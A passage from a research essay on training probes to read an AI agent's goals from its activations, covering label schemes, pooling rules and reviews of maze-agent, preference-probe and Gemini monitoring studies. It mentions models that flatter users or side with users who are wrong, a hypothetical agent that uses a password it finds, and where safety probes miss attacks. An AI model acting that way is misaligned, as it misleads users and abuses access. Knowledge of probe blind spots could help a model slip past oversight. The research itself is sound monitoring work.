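Some forward passes may involve no active goal. When a model writes the second half of a long word, it may only be completing the word. A language model can also look up information it stored while processing earlier tokens, so a goal from the prompt could stay in that stored information and enter the current pass only when it is needed. But we can't identify these passes from the token alone. Arghal and colleagues recovered their maps from tokens that only mark where one message ends and the next begins, which seem among the least likely to carry a plan.

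Other passes represent a goal that belongs to someone else. A model playing chess has to consider what its opponent wants, and a model writing a thriller has to keep track of the villain's plan. Chalmers stresses that a system which believes a war has broken out is very different from one whose goal is to start a war, although both represent the same event. If every activation from the exit-seeking agents is labelled "exit", and none comes from an agent thinking about someone else's wish to reach the exit, a decoder that only detects the idea of an exit will score perfectly. It could later label a harmless model writing a thriller as intending to commit the murder.

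Conversely, a label can fit the policy even though no forward pass represents the goal it names. Researchers have found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that is active when the model flatters its user. Chalmers points out that one can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, let alone the explicit goal of flattering them. The label "seeks the user's approval" might predict such a model's behaviour very well even if the model flatters only out of habit.

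A policy that pursues goal A in 70 per cent of episodes and goal B in the rest may have no standing goal, only a series of temporary ones. This extends Chalmers's suggestion that a model whose answer to a question changes with the wording of the prompt makes different judgements at different times and has no stable belief. If the policy's goals are only temporary, the label A is wrong about the policy as well as about 30 per cent of its passes.

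These problems would matter less if researchers could label each pass with its active goal. Chalmers notes that researchers know the right answer when they train a probe to read the positions of pieces in a board game, but that it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals when researchers have no independent information about them.

### Could a standing goal leave a constant trace?

A single label could still be right for all of a model's passes. Many networks use all their weights in every forward pass, whatever the text is about, so training that gives a model a goal might shift its activations slightly everywhere, even while it is formatting a table. To predict a label that stays the same while the text changes, the decoder would then have to ignore the text and find what the passes have in common.

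A decoder that reads standing goals would also be more useful for safety than one that reads active goals. A model that would take a password if it found one might have no active goal involving passwords during ordinary work. A decoder of standing goals could give a warning before the model found a password, while a decoder of active goals would output nothing unusual until then.

Standing desires seem to exist before they become active. In another example from the encyclopedia's article on desire, Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen, apparently because she already wanted to know what tea was available. According to the article, mood or tiredness can also change how strongly we act on a desire without changing how much we want the thing. If a model's goals are like this, a constant label could be more accurate than one that changes with every lapse in its behaviour.

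But a goal that exists in the weights need not show up in the activations. Some philosophers hold that standing desires are nothing more than dispositions to generate active ones, and it is easy to see how this could be true of a network. Suppose an artificial neuron outputs

max(0, w·x − θ)

where x is its input and θ is a threshold. If the threshold is high enough, the neuron outputs zero until a password appears in the text, and everything the model would then do with the password depends on that output. Remove the neuron, and all the other activations stay exactly the same on ordinary text. No decoder reading those activations could tell the two models apart, however many correct labels it had.

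Testing whether real goals are more like a constant shift or like this neuron requires several models for each goal. Suppose we train 24 copies of one model, six for each of four goals, and vary the style and subject of the training text within each group. We then run all 24 on the same recipes, which are unrelated to any of the goals. We train a decoder on half the models, three for each goal, and test whether it can identify the goals of the other 12.

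The decoder could not get the answer from the prompt, because every model read the same text, and it could not succeed by memorising individual models. Guessing would give about three correct answers out of 12, and would give nine or more about once in 2,500 tries. Nine or more correct answers would therefore be strong evidence of a constant trace that differs between goals. The trace might still be a side effect of the training, such as a change in vocabulary that all six models with the same goal share.

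We would have better evidence that the trace belonged to the goal if editing it in the held-out models changed their choices in diverging situations but not in others. A failed edit would be harder to interpret. Arghal and colleagues could read the map from a single layer of the maze agent with probes, but replacing activations changed the agent's choice of action only when they replaced them in all layers at once.

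If the decoder failed on the recipes but succeeded just before choices on which the goals diverge, it would be reading active goals. The policy-level labels would then have been useful only for the passes just before those choices, which make up a tenth of the training data in the example with 100 choices.

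## How can labels be made for single decisions or moments?

A policy-level label attaches the same goal to every forward pass, including passes that the goal doesn't affect. Researchers can make finer labels by scoring single decisions, or by sampling what the model would do from a particular token onwards. They can also keep coarse labels and train the decoder to find the passes where the goal matters, ask the decoder to describe only the policy, or look for a utility function in the activations.

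### Scoring one decision at a time

MEG adds up one term for each decision, so a comparison between two goals also splits into decisions. If π_A and π_B are the policies that the Boltzmann rule gives for goals A and B, the evidence from action a in situation s is the log-likelihood ratio

ℓ(a, s) = log π_A(a | s) − log π_B(a | s)

A positive value favours A and a negative one favours B. We can turn this into labels in four steps:

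1. Calculate both policies, with the same β, in every situation the agent met.
2. Keep only the diverging situations.
3. Calculate ℓ for the action the agent took. If the odds of A to B were r beforehand, the probability of A is now r·exp(ℓ) / (1 + r·exp(ℓ)).
4. Attach this probability to the activations recorded just before the action.

Suppose the exit is to a maze agent's right and the key to its left, and each goal gives +1 to the move towards its target and −1 to the other three. With β = 1.10, an agent pursuing the exit moves right 75 per cent of the time and makes each of the other moves 8 per cent of the time. A move right is then 2.2 nats of evidence that the agent is pursuing the exit rather than the key, and a move left is equally strong evidence for the key. A move up is no evidence either way, so we should leave that decision unlabelled.

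This method needs no extra runs of the agent, but it discards most of the data. If the goals diverge on one decision in ten, 10,000 labels take 100,000 decisions. The method also assumes that the agent is pursuing one of the two goals at that moment, and it cannot distinguish a change of goal from a slip. Suppose an agent with two possible moves pursues A in 95 per cent of decisions and picks the wrong move for its current goal 10 per cent of the time. In 1,000 diverging decisions, it will move towards B 140 times, but 95 of those moves will be slips. Starting from odds of 19 to 1 in favour of A accounts for this, but the probability of A is then still 0.68 after one move towards B. A second such move lowers it to 0.19, if the goal did not change between the two moves.

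The labels also follow the actions exactly. If the exit is always on the right, a decoder can predict every label correctly by reading the next move. To prevent this, we can put the exit on the right in half the mazes and on the left in the rest.

### Sampling what the model would do next

We can also stop the model at a chosen token, sample many continuations from there, and use the share that serve goal A as the label for the activations at that token. An occasional slip then affects the label much less. With 20 continuations and a true rate of 0.8, the label's standard error is about 0.09. Labelling 10,000 points takes 200,000 continuations, or 100 million tokens if each continuation is 500 tokens long.

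In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) made labels for the end of each sentence in a response, covering behaviours such as refusing a request or siding with a user who is in the wrong. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from four reasoning models, cut each response off after every sentence, and let the model finish it ten times from each point. The label was the share of those continuations that showed the behaviour. They then trained a linear probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of each sentence. On new prompts, the probe identified the more likely outcome 64 to 91 per cent of the time. For the three more realistic behaviours, its estimates of the share were typically off by 0.1 to 0.2.

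Some of that error comes from the labels. When the true rate is 0.5, an estimate from ten continuations is off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect decoder would appear to be off by that much. Noise can also look like an effect. Kortukov and colleagues give an example in which a model complied with a request in 70 per cent of continuations when its first sentence began with "Okay" and 40 per cent when it began with "Alright". They present this as a large effect of a minor difference in wording, but with ten continuations each, the gap has a standard error of 21 percentage points and could well be due to chance.

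Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, sampled up to 1,000 continuations per token and found that most fluctuations in the distribution of final answers disappear. The distribution stays almost flat over long stretches and changes sharply at a few "forking points". Between these points, samples from neighbouring tokens can help estimate a label. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, using neighbouring samples made the estimates as accurate as taking 3.3 times as many samples without them. Sampling at fewer tokens saves money but can miss the forks. Near them, the error rose from 0.07 with a spacing of four tokens to 0.16 with a spacing of sixteen. Using neighbouring samples did not help at the largest forks, where a change of goal would matter most. The experiments used multiple-choice questions and two fairly small models, so agents with longer tasks may behave differently.

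Training labels can be less precise than test labels. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is linear in the label, so random errors average out. One continuation from each of 200,000 points therefore gives the decoder the same target as 20 continuations from each of 10,000 points, with more variety in the activations.

The main problem is that the label describes the model's tendency from that point on, including goals it forms later. More samples do not solve this. Suppose a coding agent is about to open a file that it does not know contains a password, and it uses the password in 60 per cent of continuations. The label for "use the password" is 0.6, although the agent cannot yet have that goal.

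A model's action when forced to act at once can be compared with its action after reasoning. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) interrupted a model's reasoning after each sentence and forced it to answer, 100 times per sentence. They also let it finish reasoning from each point. Sentences containing calculations changed the forced answers most, while sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had more influence on the answers the model reached after it finished reasoning. If a maze agent moves towards the key 10 per cent of the time when forced and 70 per cent of the time after reasoning, most of that tendency depends on reasoning it has not yet done when forced to move. However, forcing an answer puts the model in an unusual situation, so a forced move may reflect habit.

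A tendency can also persist after the sentence that states it is removed. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures how many times one must remove a sentence's content before it stops reappearing later in the reasoning. If a plan to fetch the key keeps reappearing after the sentence stating it is removed, that sentence was probably not the plan's source.

Kortukov and colleagues suggest that their probes capture the model's intentions, but an outcome can be predictable without being intended. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that a linear probe could predict after a few tokens of reasoning whether the final answer would be correct. The model was presumably trying to answer correctly either way, so the probe may have been detecting the problem's difficulty. Kortukov and colleagues also used their predictions to control behaviour, by generating several candidate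 sentences at each step and keeping the one with the best score. This reduced the rate at which one model sided with users who were in the wrong from 70 to 14 per cent. But selecting sentences with any accurate predictor could have this effect, whether or not the model itself uses the information that the probe detects.

### Letting the decoder find the relevant passes

Another option is to keep one label per episode and let training determine which passes it describes. This is multiple-instance learning, in which each label belongs to a group of examples and we don't know which members of the group justify it. The decoder scores each pass and pools the scores into one. If hᵢ is the activation in pass i out of N and w is a list of weights, the pooled score z can be

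mean: z = (1/N) Σᵢ w·hᵢ

maximum: z = maxᵢ w·hᵢ

attention: z = Σᵢ αᵢ(w·hᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

Here q is a second list of learned weights, which determines how much each pass counts.

Mean pooling assumes that a reasonable share of passes carry the goal, while maximum pooling assumes that one is enough. Attention pooling allows any number but assumes that the decoder can recognise the relevant passes from their activations. If ten passes carry the goal and score 5 on average, while all others score 0 on average, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, then the mean over an episode of 200 passes is 0.25 with noise of 0.07, which is easy to detect. Over 20,000 passes, the mean is 0.0025 with noise of 0.007, which is too faint to detect. Maximum pooling still works at that length, because the highest of 20,000 noise values is only about 4. But the highest noise value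 rises with the length of the episode, so maximum pooling eventually produces false alarms.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found both problems when they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| Pooling | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged |
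|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in testing | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within windows of ten tokens, then the highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Including long prompts in the training data made training 22 times as expensive. The windows performed almost as well without those prompts, and windows would suit a goal that is active for a sentence or two. However, a goal may be harder to find than a request for a cyberattack, which is explicit in the prompt.

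Attention pooling has had mixed results elsewhere. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), it did worse than mean pooling. According to the paper, when examples of one class are rare, training does little to make the decoder attend to the tokens that reveal that class. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), mean pooling performed poorly, but attention often concentrated on a single token.

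It is safer to fit the weights with the same pooling rule that the decoder will use. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token and used them to score every token. Taking the maximum of these scores was worse than reading the last token in all six comparisons. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) takes the maximum separately for each number in the activation. This can combine numbers from different tokens into an activation that never occurred in any pass, so taking the maximum of the scores is better for finding active goals.

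Multiple-instance learning needs only one label per episode, but a decoder can get the episode right for the wrong reason. For example, it might rely on the last few tokens, after the agent has picked up the key. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the scores of single tokens, so it can also display them as a heatmap. But training checks only the pooled score, so a high score for one token does not show that the goal was active there. With maximum pooling, a negative label also implies that no forward pass carried the goal. An agent might spend fifty tokens intending to fetch the key, then change its mind and go to the exit. The label "not key" would then train the decoder to ignore a real intention.

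### Describing the policy from many passes

If the label describes a policy, the decoder's output can describe the policy too. We could give the decoder activations from, say, 50 passes in different situations and train it to predict the policy's MEG score for each candidate goal. This assumes that the 50 passes are representative of the situations over which MEG averages.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models to make such predictions. They ran a reasoning model ten times on each prompt, and ten more times on versions with one part of the prompt removed. One forecaster predicted how likely a new run was to give the same answer. Another predicted how much removing each part would reduce that likelihood, which is similar to counterfactual consistency.

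The forecasters each read the text of a single run and were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same text. However, they began as copies of the reasoning model, and their accuracy fell when the researchers trained only the final prediction layers. Their success therefore depended partly on changing the copies' activations, so it does not show how much a decoder could read from the original activations.

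The main difficulty is collecting enough policies, since each provides only one label. Levy and colleagues avoided this by treating the model's behaviour on each prompt as a separate case. A decoder trained on one label per policy may be accurate about the policy but useless for detecting that an agent has just switched goals.

### A utility function over hidden states

MacDermott and colleagues leave to future work their idea of applying MEG to hidden states, the activations that a network passes from one layer to the next. The simplest utility function would be linear:

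U = Σₜ θ·hₜ

where hₜ is the hidden state after action t and θ is a list of weights. The search would move θ towards the agent's average hidden state and away from the model policy's.

We could then calculate θ·h for any forward pass without a list of candidate goals. The result would measure how good the current state is according to the inferred utility function, but we would still have to interpret θ.

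The calculation would take a lot of compute, because it requires the hidden states that other actions would have produced. In a maze, many routes lead to the same square, but a language model's hidden state depends on all the text so far, so each route needs its own run. Ten decisions with four possible moves each give about a million routes. Looking only one step ahead takes four runs per decision but misses any plan longer than one move.

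The method assumes that the hidden states represent the outcomes that determine the agent's utility. They also contain information about the action the agent has just taken, so the utility function could reward whatever the agent did. For the maze agent, a linear function could do this for up to 2,880 two-way decisions, one for each number in an activation, if the differences between the hidden states are linearly independent. A high score would mean little unless the score was also high on decisions left out of the fit.

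### Which tokens to record

When a model reasons at length before acting, we have to decide which of its many forward passes to record. Arghal and colleagues recorded the last three tokens before the reasoning and the last three after it. The first set is better for decoding longer plans, and the second for decoding the next move. All six tokens are the same in every episode, so a decoder can't get the answer from the tokens themselves.

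Most tokens contain little information about the exact words to come. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on ordinary text to predict later tokens, and at a distance of eight tokens the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. Broad tendencies can be predicted from further away. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) used activations from the prompt alone to predict whether a model would refuse to answer or would ignore the required format, although longer outputs were harder to predict. A decoder may therefore detect that an agent is heading for the key well before it can identify the next five moves.

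Recording activations after the action is risky. Kortukov and colleagues trained a second set of probes only on activations from final answers, where the behaviour had already happened, and these probes were much worse at predicting the behaviour from earlier reasoning. Similarly, a decoder trained on activations recorded after a maze agent has picked up the key may learn to recognise the pickup instead of the intention before it.

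We may also be able to read a goal at positions where it doesn't affect the action. Arghal and colleagues could read the maze from the chat-format tokens, but the agent's moves changed only when they replaced activations at the tokens that described the maze or at the token just before the move.

### A small experiment with two goals

Scoring single decisions and sampling continuations work well together. Suppose an agent writes about 200 tokens before each move, and we want to train a decoder to tell whether it is heading for the exit or for a useless key.

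1. Build 1,000 mazes in which the best first moves towards the exit and the key are opposite. Put the exit on the right in half of them and on the left in the rest.
2. Sample ten first moves in each maze (10,000 runs). Keep the 200 mazes where the agent goes for the key most often and 200 others at random, with left and right still balanced. Discard these samples, because picking the highest shares also picks lucky runs.
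3. Let the agent reason and move once in each of the 400 mazes. Record activations just before the reasoning, at the end of a sentence about halfway through, and just before the move.
4. Sample 20 continuations from each of the first two points, stopping at the next move (16,000 continuations). This leaves less room for goals that the agent forms later.
5. At the same two points, cut the reasoning short and ask for a move 20 times (16,000 short answers).
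6. In 100 other mazes, tell the agent to pursue only the exit ten times and only the key ten times (2,000 runs), to measure how often it slips.

This takes 44,000 samples and about 5 million tokens. If a share p of the moves go towards the exit and the agent moves towards the wrong target a share e of the time, the share of continuations in which it is pursuing the exit is

g = (p − e) / (1 − 2e)

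ignoring moves towards neither target. With p = 0.8 and e = 0.1, g is 0.875, with a standard error of 0.11. This is the label for the first two points. We should drop points where the forced moves differ from the full continuations by more than 0.25, about two standard errors, because the tendency there may depend on later reasoning.

Further sampling just before the move would add little, because the reasoning has usually determined the move by then. We therefore take the starting odds from the first point and update them with the log-likelihood ratio of the actual move. If g was 0.875 at the first point, the odds were 7 to 1 for the exit. A move towards the key divides those odds by 9, so the probability of the exit falls to 0.44.

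We can train on 280 mazes and test on the other 120, keeping all the points from a maze in the same set. An accuracy of 80 per cent at one position would then have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Because the exit is on the left as often as on the right, neither its position nor the direction of the next move alone predicts the goal. A linear probe trained with the usual loss would not gain from adding the two together, since "exit" is the correct label both when the exit and the move are on the right and when both are on the left.

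## What have experiments found when goals and activations were studied together?

The experiment closest to the proposal trained a probe using utilities fitted to a language model's choices as labels. Other researchers took labels from how they had trained a model, the contents of a maze or an agent's next moves. One group looked for goals inside a network without training a decoder. None of these studies used MEG or counterfactual consistency as a label, so they test only parts of the proposal.

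### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

We can look for a model's preferences without a list of candidate goals by asking it to choose between many pairs of options and working out a utility for each option. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this with 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, presenting the options in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each option as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

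P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. As in MEG, a larger difference in utility makes the better option a more reliable choice.

No utility function can explain a model's choices if it chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. If a coin toss settled each preference, a quarter of triples would form such a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent did. However, the models were answering questions about hypothetical events and might not act on the preferences they stated.

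Mazeika and colleagues also report that models represent these utilities internally. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such representations using choices about what to do. They studied two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, in four steps:

1. They offered the model pairs of tasks and let it choose which one to complete. From these choices they calculated a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, which included maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests.
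2. They showed the model one task at a time and recorded its activations at the token that marks the end of the user's message.
3. They trained a linear probe on 4,000 of the tasks to predict the utility from the activation, and used another 1,000 to tune it.
4. They tested the probe on the remaining 1,000 tasks, with utilities from a separate round of choices.

The correlation between predicted and measured utility was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics left out of the probe's training, the correlation was still 0.83 for Gemma and 0.87 for Qwen. A probe did worse when it was trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model, which encodes what a task is about but has no access to Gemma's or Qwen's activations.

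This design avoids having only one label per policy. Each task has its own utility, so a single frozen model supplied thousands of different labels. The labels came from the model's choices between pairs of tasks, while the activations came from the model reading one task alone. A single forward pass can therefore contain information about a tendency that shows up across many choices.

But a preference for a task is not the same as a goal. A high utility for a maths problem means the model tends to pick it, but we can't infer from this what the model is trying to achieve while solving it. A similar probe for the maze agent might show that the agent prefers mazes with keys, but not whether it is heading for the key.

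The probe's output also changed with the situation, while a fixed label for the whole policy would not. Gilg and colleagues paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic and had the probe score a response that complied with each. In the model's default state, responses to the harmful requests scored 4.52 lower on average than responses to the harmless ones. When the prompt told the model to play an evil character, they scored 1.15 higher. With the text-embedding model, they scored 3.23 lower in the default state and 1.01 lower with the evil character. The wording of the conversation may therefore explain some of the change in the probe's scores, but it does not explain why the harmful requests went from scoring lower to scoring higher.

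In another test, the researchers wrote in the prompt that the model adored or hated something, such as cheese. Changes in the probe's output for tasks on that subject correlated at about 0.95 with changes in the model's choices. This is close to a counterfactual test of the decoder, because the researchers changed something the preference should depend on and checked that the probe's output changed too.

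The probe also responded to whether statements were true, not only to preferences between tasks. On Gemma, its scores for true and false statements differed by 1.9 standard deviations, which is enough to pick the true statement from a true-false pair about 91 per cent of the time if the scores are roughly normal. Gilg and colleagues count this as successful generalisation, since a model may favour true statements. But it also makes goals harder to read, because a probe trained on utilities may learn a broad difference between good and bad, and a high output could have several causes.

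The researchers also tested whether the probe had learned only the default character's preferences. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the default ones, yet the probe predicted them with a correlation of 0.24, so its predictions must have relied on something the two characters share. But that correlation accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation, so a decoder trained on a model's ordinary behaviour could be a poor guide to its goals when it plays a different role.

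### Labels from the way a model was trained

The probe for task preferences assumes that the model has preferences and estimates what they are. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted to measure whether a policy pursues any goal at all. They generate policies in three ways:

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks a policy at random from all possible policies.
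- Uniform reward sampling (URS) gives every state or transition a random reward and then finds a near-optimal policy for those rewards.
- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) gives random rewards to only some states or transitions, gives the others almost nothing, and again finds a near-optimal policy.

The score of a policy π is a ratio of two probabilities, such as

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

A policy scores highly if optimising a random reward is much more likely to produce it than choosing actions at random. Calculating this directly would mean considering every possible reward function, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. If the training set contains equal numbers of each and the classifier gives a policy a probability p of coming from URS, Bayes' rule gives

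G(π) = p / (1 − p)

A policy with p = 0.8 therefore has a score of 4. The same method works for USS and URS, where the ratio measures whether a sparse reward explains the policy better than a dense one. The idea is that an agent with few rewards to collect has to look further ahead.

They first tried this in 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions. Policies that optimised some reward chose fewer actions that left the agent in the same state, and passed through states from which it could reach more of the other states. These features could separate optimised policies from random ones, but not policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

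The results were also mixed in Taxi, a game in which a taxi has to collect a passenger and deliver them to the right place. The researchers trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, and classifiers learned to tell them apart. But the classifiers rated policies trained on the game's own reward as strongly dense, although most of that reward comes from a single delivery. In another test, the researchers replaced every action in a set of policies with a different one, but kept the taxi in place wherever it had stayed before, and the ratings did not change. The classifiers had apparently learned to measure how often the taxi stayed in place, which has little to do with where it was trying to go. Xu and Rivera call their Taxi tests inconclusive.

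For language models, they replaced rewards with training losses. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They trained one copy on the loss from every token in each solution (the dense loss) and another on the loss from one random token (the sparse loss). They then trained a classifier to tell the two copies apart from their activations, and tested it on copies fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems, Orca. Its sparsity score was highest for the copy trained on one token, lower for the copy trained on ten, and lowest for the copy trained on all of them. A second classifier, trained with a ten-token copy in place of the one-token copy, also scored the one-token copy as the most sparse.

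Something in the activations therefore varies with the training method and is still detectable after a change of dataset. It is unlikely to be goal-directedness. If Lᵢ is the loss on token i of a solution with N tokens, the dense loss is

(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / N

and the sparse loss is Lᵢ for a randomly chosen i. The average of the sparse loss over all the tokens it might choose is exactly the dense loss. Both copies are learning to write the same solutions, and one of them simply gets a noisier signal. A classifier that detected only the effects of this noise would put the three copies in the same order.

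The analogy with rewards is also weak because a language model trained on one random token still gets immediate feedback on what that token should have been. An agent with a sparse reward needs to plan because it may have to take many steps before it gets any reward.

Reward sparsity would be an unreliable sign of goal-directedness even if the researchers had used real rewards. With potential shaping, the same exit-seeking policy is optimal both for a single reward at the exit and for small rewards at each step towards it.

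The label "sparse" does not name a goal. It also came from only one of the two versions of the model, so the decoder could have predicted it from any lasting difference between the versions. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that the decoder may have learned features of the fine-tuning process.

Labels based on training can also fail completely. Rajcic and Søgaard used the raw weights of up to 1,000 networks to try to predict which of two tasks each had learned. The attempt failed even though the tasks were easy (separating two clusters of points), and non-linear classifiers did no better than linear ones. Rajcic and Søgaard think this is because many different sets of weights can implement the same goal.

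For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by a and then by b. It computes 6x if a = 2 and b = 3, if a = −2 and b = −3, or if a = 6 and b = 1. If training is equally likely to end with either pair of signs, each weight averages zero across training runs whatever the task, so a linear classifier has almost nothing to use. In a larger network, the hidden neurons can also be reordered without changing what the network computes, and ten neurons have about 3.6 million possible orders.

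Activations can have the same problem. The hidden neuron in this example outputs 2x in one network and −2x in another, so a decoder trained on activations from many separately trained networks could fail for the same reason as the classifiers of weights. This problem doesn't arise for a decoder for one frozen model, because the model's neurons keep their order and signs. It also doesn't arise for fine-tuned copies of one model as long as their weights stay close to the original, which may be why the activations of the Llama copies were so much easier to classify. A language model's weights stay the same while it switches from one goal to another, so even a perfect classifier of weights could not identify the goal that is active in a particular forward pass.

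### The contents of a maze and the next move

Arghal and colleagues scored the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B. They also trained one probe on its activations to predict what was in each square of the maze, and another to predict the agent's moves. They did not use the behavioural scores as labels for the probes.

The agent passed several behavioural tests of whether it was pursuing the exit. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a maze, or swapping the start and the exit, made no statistically significant difference to how often it succeeded or how many of its moves were optimal. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the exit every time. When a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes, it reached the exit in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent without the key, but with about 100 runs of each kind, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

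To decode the agent's representation of the maze, the researchers trained probes to predict, from an activation and the coordinates of one square, whether that square contained the agent, the exit, a wall or open space. In 11 by 11 mazes, a small neural network classified 75.7 per cent of squares correctly, and a linear probe 39.1 per cent. The neural network often labelled several neighbouring squares as the exit. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the exit were still less than two squares off on average, even in 15 by 15 mazes.

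The gap between the two probes is weak evidence that the model encodes the maze non-linearly, though Arghal and colleagues interpret it that way. The linear probe had little chance of succeeding because it adds one term for the activation to another for the coordinates. The difference between its exit scores for any two squares is therefore the same in every maze, so it ranks the squares in the same order however clearly the activation encodes the exit's position. Training a separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

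The decoded maps can help to explain the agent's mistakes. The researchers compared the agent's moves with the best moves on each decoded map, which shows the agent and the exit where the probe placed them. On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. About 13 per cent of its moves were wrong in the real maze, and 57.9 per cent of those were right on the decoded map.

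A behavioural score based on the real maze counts all 13 moves as evidence against "exit". But if the agent was wrong about where the exit was, seven or eight of those moves may be evidence for "exit". Correcting these scores with a decoder of the agent's beliefs could therefore give better labels for a decoder of goals.

It is too early to rely on this correction, because some errors in the decoded map may come from the probe rather than the agent. The real maze predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did, and about 87 per cent of them were optimal in the real maze. Moving the exit to a nearby square at random would also make some wrong moves count as right. We could measure how often this happens by shifting the exit and the agent in the real maze by the same distances as the probe's errors, but in random directions. If these random shifts explained nearly as many mistakes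 as the decoded map, the map would be weak evidence of the agent's beliefs.

The labels for the second probe were the agent's subsequent moves, up to ten at a time. The probe was trained on 3,000 trajectories and had to output the whole sequence at once, so it could not use its earlier predictions to predict later moves. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5 per cent of the time before the agent's reasoning and 66.5 per cent after it, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

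Random guessing is easy to beat because an agent in a corridor often makes the same move several times in a row. A probe that had learned only which routes are common would also do better than 0.1 per cent. Even after the reasoning, when the model has usually chosen its move, the probe missed a third of the moves. The labels record those moves exactly, so a decoder can do badly even with correct labels and a move already chosen.

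Neither probe can show which goal the agent is pursuing. The exit is on the map whether the agent is heading for it or for a useless key, and the next move is the same if both lie in the same direction. Labels for the goal would have to come from situations where reaching the exit and reaching the key require different moves.

### A network that goes to the cheese or to the corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied such situations in a different maze-solving network, one of several that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. During training, the cheese was always within the 5-by-5 square region in the top right corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere and examined 5,239 mazes in which the network had to choose, at some square, between the route to the cheese and the route to the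 corner.

The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances: the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, the straight-line distance between them, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The network was less likely to reach cheese that was far away. They conclude that the network has at least two goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

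A single label for this policy would be "cheese", because it usually goes there, but that label would be wrong for up to 1,500 of the 5,239 mazes and would hide the pattern in the network's choices. If we treat each maze as one choice between two options, the MEG score for cheese is just under 0.1 nats, which makes the network look as if it seeks cheese but often makes mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that it goes to the cheese 95 per cent of the time when the cheese is near and 48 per cent of the time when it is far, and that half the mazes are of each kind. The score would be 0.49 nats when the cheese is near and almost zero when it is far, but the overall score would not show this difference.

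Labelling each maze separately would be better, but the decoder would then have to meet a higher standard. Always answering "cheese" is right 71.4 per cent of the time, and predicting from the three distances alone is right 82.4 per cent of the time. A decoder with 80 per cent accuracy might therefore have learned only how far away the cheese is.

Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network, where the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. They inspected these channels for mazes with the cheese in different places, without training a decoder, and found 11 that had high values at the position of the cheese. This was possible because the layer keeps the spatial layout of the maze. A language model's activations have no such layout, so a researcher could not find its goals in the same way.

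These channels show where the cheese is, but not whether the network is going there. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with the cheese far from the corner, the network sometimes went to the corner instead of the new position, just as it sometimes fails to go to real cheese. A decoder that read only these channels could therefore output "cheese" while the network was heading for the corner.

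### Changing the activations

Three of the studies tested whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing the activations and measuring whether the model's choices changed.

| Study | Change to the activations | Effect on the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Gilg and colleagues (Gemma only) | Adding the probe's weights to the activations for one task and subtracting them from those for the other | Moved the chance of choosing a task from about 1% to about 99%, depending on which task got the boost |
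| Mini and colleagues | Copying the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese in a different place | Changed the likeliest move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes |
| Mini and colleagues | Copying the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place | Changed it in 11% |
| Arghal and colleagues | Copying one layer from a maze with the agent or the exit moved | Changed the move in none of 456 runs |
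| Arghal and colleagues | Copying all layers from such a maze | Changed the move every time |

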